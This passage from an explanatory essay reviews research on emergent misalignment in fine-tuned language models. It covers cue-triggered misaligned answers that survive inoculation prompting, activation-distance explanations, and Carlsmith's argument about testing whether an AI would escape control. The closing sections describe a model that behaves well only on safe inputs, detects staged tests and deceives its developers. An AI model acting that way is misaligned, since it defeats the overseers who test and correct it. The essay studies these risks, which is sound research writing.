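| the same tasks | secure code | no |
| flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching | the same flawed code | no |

The comparison with the two controls is an example of Mill's method of difference. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so training on programming tasks was not enough to cause it. When the flawed code stayed the same but the requests said it was for teaching, the effect did not appear either, so flawed code alone was not enough. Betley and colleagues suggested that when a user asks for flawed code, the answer does not imply bad intentions.

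Models from the first and last rows nevertheless behave similarly when they write programs. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the teaching examples wrote flawed code about as often as models trained on the original examples. Testing only their programming would have revealed little difference between them.

The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight questions they had selected for interesting behaviour, but only 6%, the figure Peirce would have trusted, on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

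The effects of harmless examples can also spread in this way. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, report that when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on outdated bird names, it took on a nineteenth-century manner more broadly, though the effect was much weaker in models whose parameters are public.

### Remedies that work on the usual questions

The teaching control suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples that show it, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%.

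Dubiński and colleagues suspected that such remedies tie the bad behaviour to certain inputs without removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching examples and got almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they put the same questions inside a message from someone preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with a rate of 0.3%.

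They also diluted the bad examples with harmless ones. One set mixed flawed code with ordinary helpful conversations, and another mixed poisonous fish recipes with safe recipes for other dishes.

| Fine-tuning examples | Model | Usual questions | Questions with a cue from the bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% flawed code | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% flawed code | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
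| 90% flawed code | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | up to 8.7% |

The cue for the flawed code was an instruction to write the answer inside Python code, and the cue for the recipes was a mention of fish or the sea. The 8.7% figure comes from a prompt in which the user was bored on a fishing trip. When the user was bored on a road trip, none of the answers were misaligned.

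Dubiński and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of eight questions. If all 800 are harmless, the model's rate of harmful answers to those questions is probably below 0.4%, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no harmful answers would be under 5%. But this calculation covers only the eight questions asked. A question about fishing had no chance of being in the sample, like Australian swans in a sample of European swans.

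Further training on harmless examples did better. After 10,000 of them, a GPT-4o model first trained on flawed code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, even with the cue. Inoculation prompting was less reliable. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on flawed code with an instruction that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, harmless instructions, such as one to be truth-seeking, brought misaligned answers back. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

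In another experiment, the examples were obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When the inoculating instruction was present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the examples, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In some experiments, even an instruction with the opposite meaning could trigger misalignment if its wording was similar. Someone choosing test questions would be unlikely to guess that similar wording could have this effect.

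### How general is the effect, and what explains it?

These experiments used a few models, so applying their results to other models requires a further induction. Schreiber and Goldstein tested it by fine-tuning two versions each of GPT-4o and twelve open models, whose parameters are public, one version on flawed code and the other on secure code. They then compared how the two versions completed 240 unfinished sentences, subtracting one score from the other to allow for any damage that fine-tuning on code does by itself.

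The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the twelve open models showed it in both training runs. Those two have more than 200 billion parameters, and across all the models the effect tended to grow with size. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on thirteen sets of examples and found no clear relationship with size. It also warns that any single rate of misalignment depends on the questions, the judge, and the judge's cutoff for misalignment. For now, developers have little basis for predicting one model's rate from another's.

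Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, they could have stopped training before the misalignment was detectable and kept at least 90% of the programming skill. But an effect too small to detect on one set of questions may be larger on another. When they used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, one model whose training had stopped early behaved much like its fully trained version.

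*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces the basic effect but finds it more brittle than earlier work implied, and suggests that part of it may come from superficial features of the examples and from choices in the evaluation. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misalignment, reports that the effect can occur without bad examples. After fine-tuning on harmless aesthetic preferences, 54 of a model's 918 coherent answers (5.88%) counted as misaligned, about the same as some published rates for models fine-tuned on flawed code. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model has picked up bad intentions from its examples.

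Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, propose an explanation based on similarity. Inside a network, each prompt produces a long list of numbers called activations, which can be treated as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the angle between the arrow for each of 822 test prompts and the average arrow for the fine-tuning prompts. They defined distance as one minus the cosine of this angle, so arrows pointing the same way are at distance 0 and arrows at right angles are at distance 1.

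After fine-tuning, prompts at a smaller distance drew more harmful answers. Over twelve combinations of model and examples, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. For the same models before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards.

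The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well anyone could predict the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer that gave the best correlation for each model. Still, they found the pattern across many layers. It also fits the experiments with cues, if a fish recipe is closer to a question about a fishing trip than to one about a road trip. Quine thought that animals generalise by an inborn sense of similarity. A model's activations, which researchers can measure, seem to play a comparable role.

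This similarity depends on both format and content. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, keeping its meaning, it caused much less misalignment. Across the models and sets of examples they tried, changing the format reduced the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also dispute the popular explanation that fine-tuning gives a model an evil character. When they instructed a model to play such a character, its harmful answers did not tend to become rarer with distance.

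### Testing for situations that nobody can safely create

Even though the effects of training can spread in such unexpected ways, some machine-learning researchers are hopeful that test results will carry over to new systems and situations, because findings in their field have often generalised surprisingly far. For example, in 2013 researchers discovered adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them. Networks with quite different designs and training have since turned out to have the same weakness, and the main partial remedy is still to train on such inputs.

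Networks may also go wrong in only a few ways. A network trained on American street scenes would probably treat a French sign as the American sign it most resembles, or ignore the words. If there are only a few plausible rules, a few well-chosen tests could show which one a network follows.

Biology offers some encouragement, because some discoveries about genes made in bacteria and the viruses that infect them also hold, with some changes, for people. Physics is a less suitable comparison, as the hopeful researchers admit, because physical laws have symmetries that machine learning may lack. A law of motion has the same form everywhere, but nobody has found a comparable principle for neural networks. Even in biology, investigators have to know which findings to project. Elephants have genes, as bacteria do, but they don't reproduce by splitting in two.

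In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a difference between tested and untested cases that testers cannot remove. A sufficiently powerful AI system might some day have a real opportunity to escape human control, and its developers would be relying on it not to escape. They cannot test it by giving it that opportunity, because if it failed, they might be unable to correct the mistake. They therefore have to infer how it will behave on dangerous inputs from how it behaves on safe ones, which Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes".

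He does not think the problem is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him if given the chance, although the friend has never had it. Engineers also got the moon landing right on the first attempt. And a system needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every imaginable one.

The examples of the friend and the moon landing both depend on background knowledge. People have long experience of friends, including many who could have harmed each other, and the engineers relied on physics that others had tested elsewhere. People have much less experience of advanced AI systems. Carlsmith answers that researchers can gain it quickly by running a system on enormous numbers of safe inputs, changing one thing at a time, much faster and more cheaply than they could ever experiment on people.

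In his example, developers train a system to do its tasks without pressing a button that would give it more computing power, but it never meets fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, during training. To find out whether it will still leave the button alone when it does meet them, the developers can also keep fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training, then watch what it does when it first meets each group. If it never presses the button, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans. They have learned that its behaviour does not vary from one group of fans to another, much as someone who has emptied several bags of marbles learns that each bag is uniform.

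However, all these groups contain only safe inputs, where the system has no real chance of escaping control. The system may behave well everywhere, or only on safe inputs. Both hypotheses predict good behaviour on every safe input, so successful tests on such inputs give no evidence for one over the other. Staging a fake opportunity to escape might distinguish the hypotheses, but a capable model may detect the test and behave well for that reason.

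Carlsmith accepts that the step from safe to dangerous inputs may be unlike any change that developers can study safely, especially if the system becomes more capable at the same time. He therefore divides the problem into four parts. Developers must get the system to follow instructions on safe inputs and be able to tell whether it does. They must make sure that it is not behaving well just to deceive them. They must also rule out other reasons why its behaviour might change on dangerous inputs, and give it instructions that forbid the dangerous behaviour. He considers deliberate deception the hardest part and writing the instructions comparatively easy.

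This division helps because the two hypotheses about escape are hard to separate mainly when the system might be hiding something. If developers could rule that out by other means, such as studying what happens inside the network, the results with different groups of fans would count for more. Physicists did not have to drop an elephant, because they knew what elephants and metals consist of and could compare materials that differed in the quantities that might matter. Researchers who knew which internal quantities a model's behaviour depends on could choose their safe tests in the same way. Li and colleagues made a modest start with the distances they measured, but they checked their predictions only on prompts that were safe to try.

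Carlsmith doubts that such methods would remove all the uncertainty. He notes that much of it would remain even if people were deciding whether to give the same power to a human, who might also behave differently with that power.
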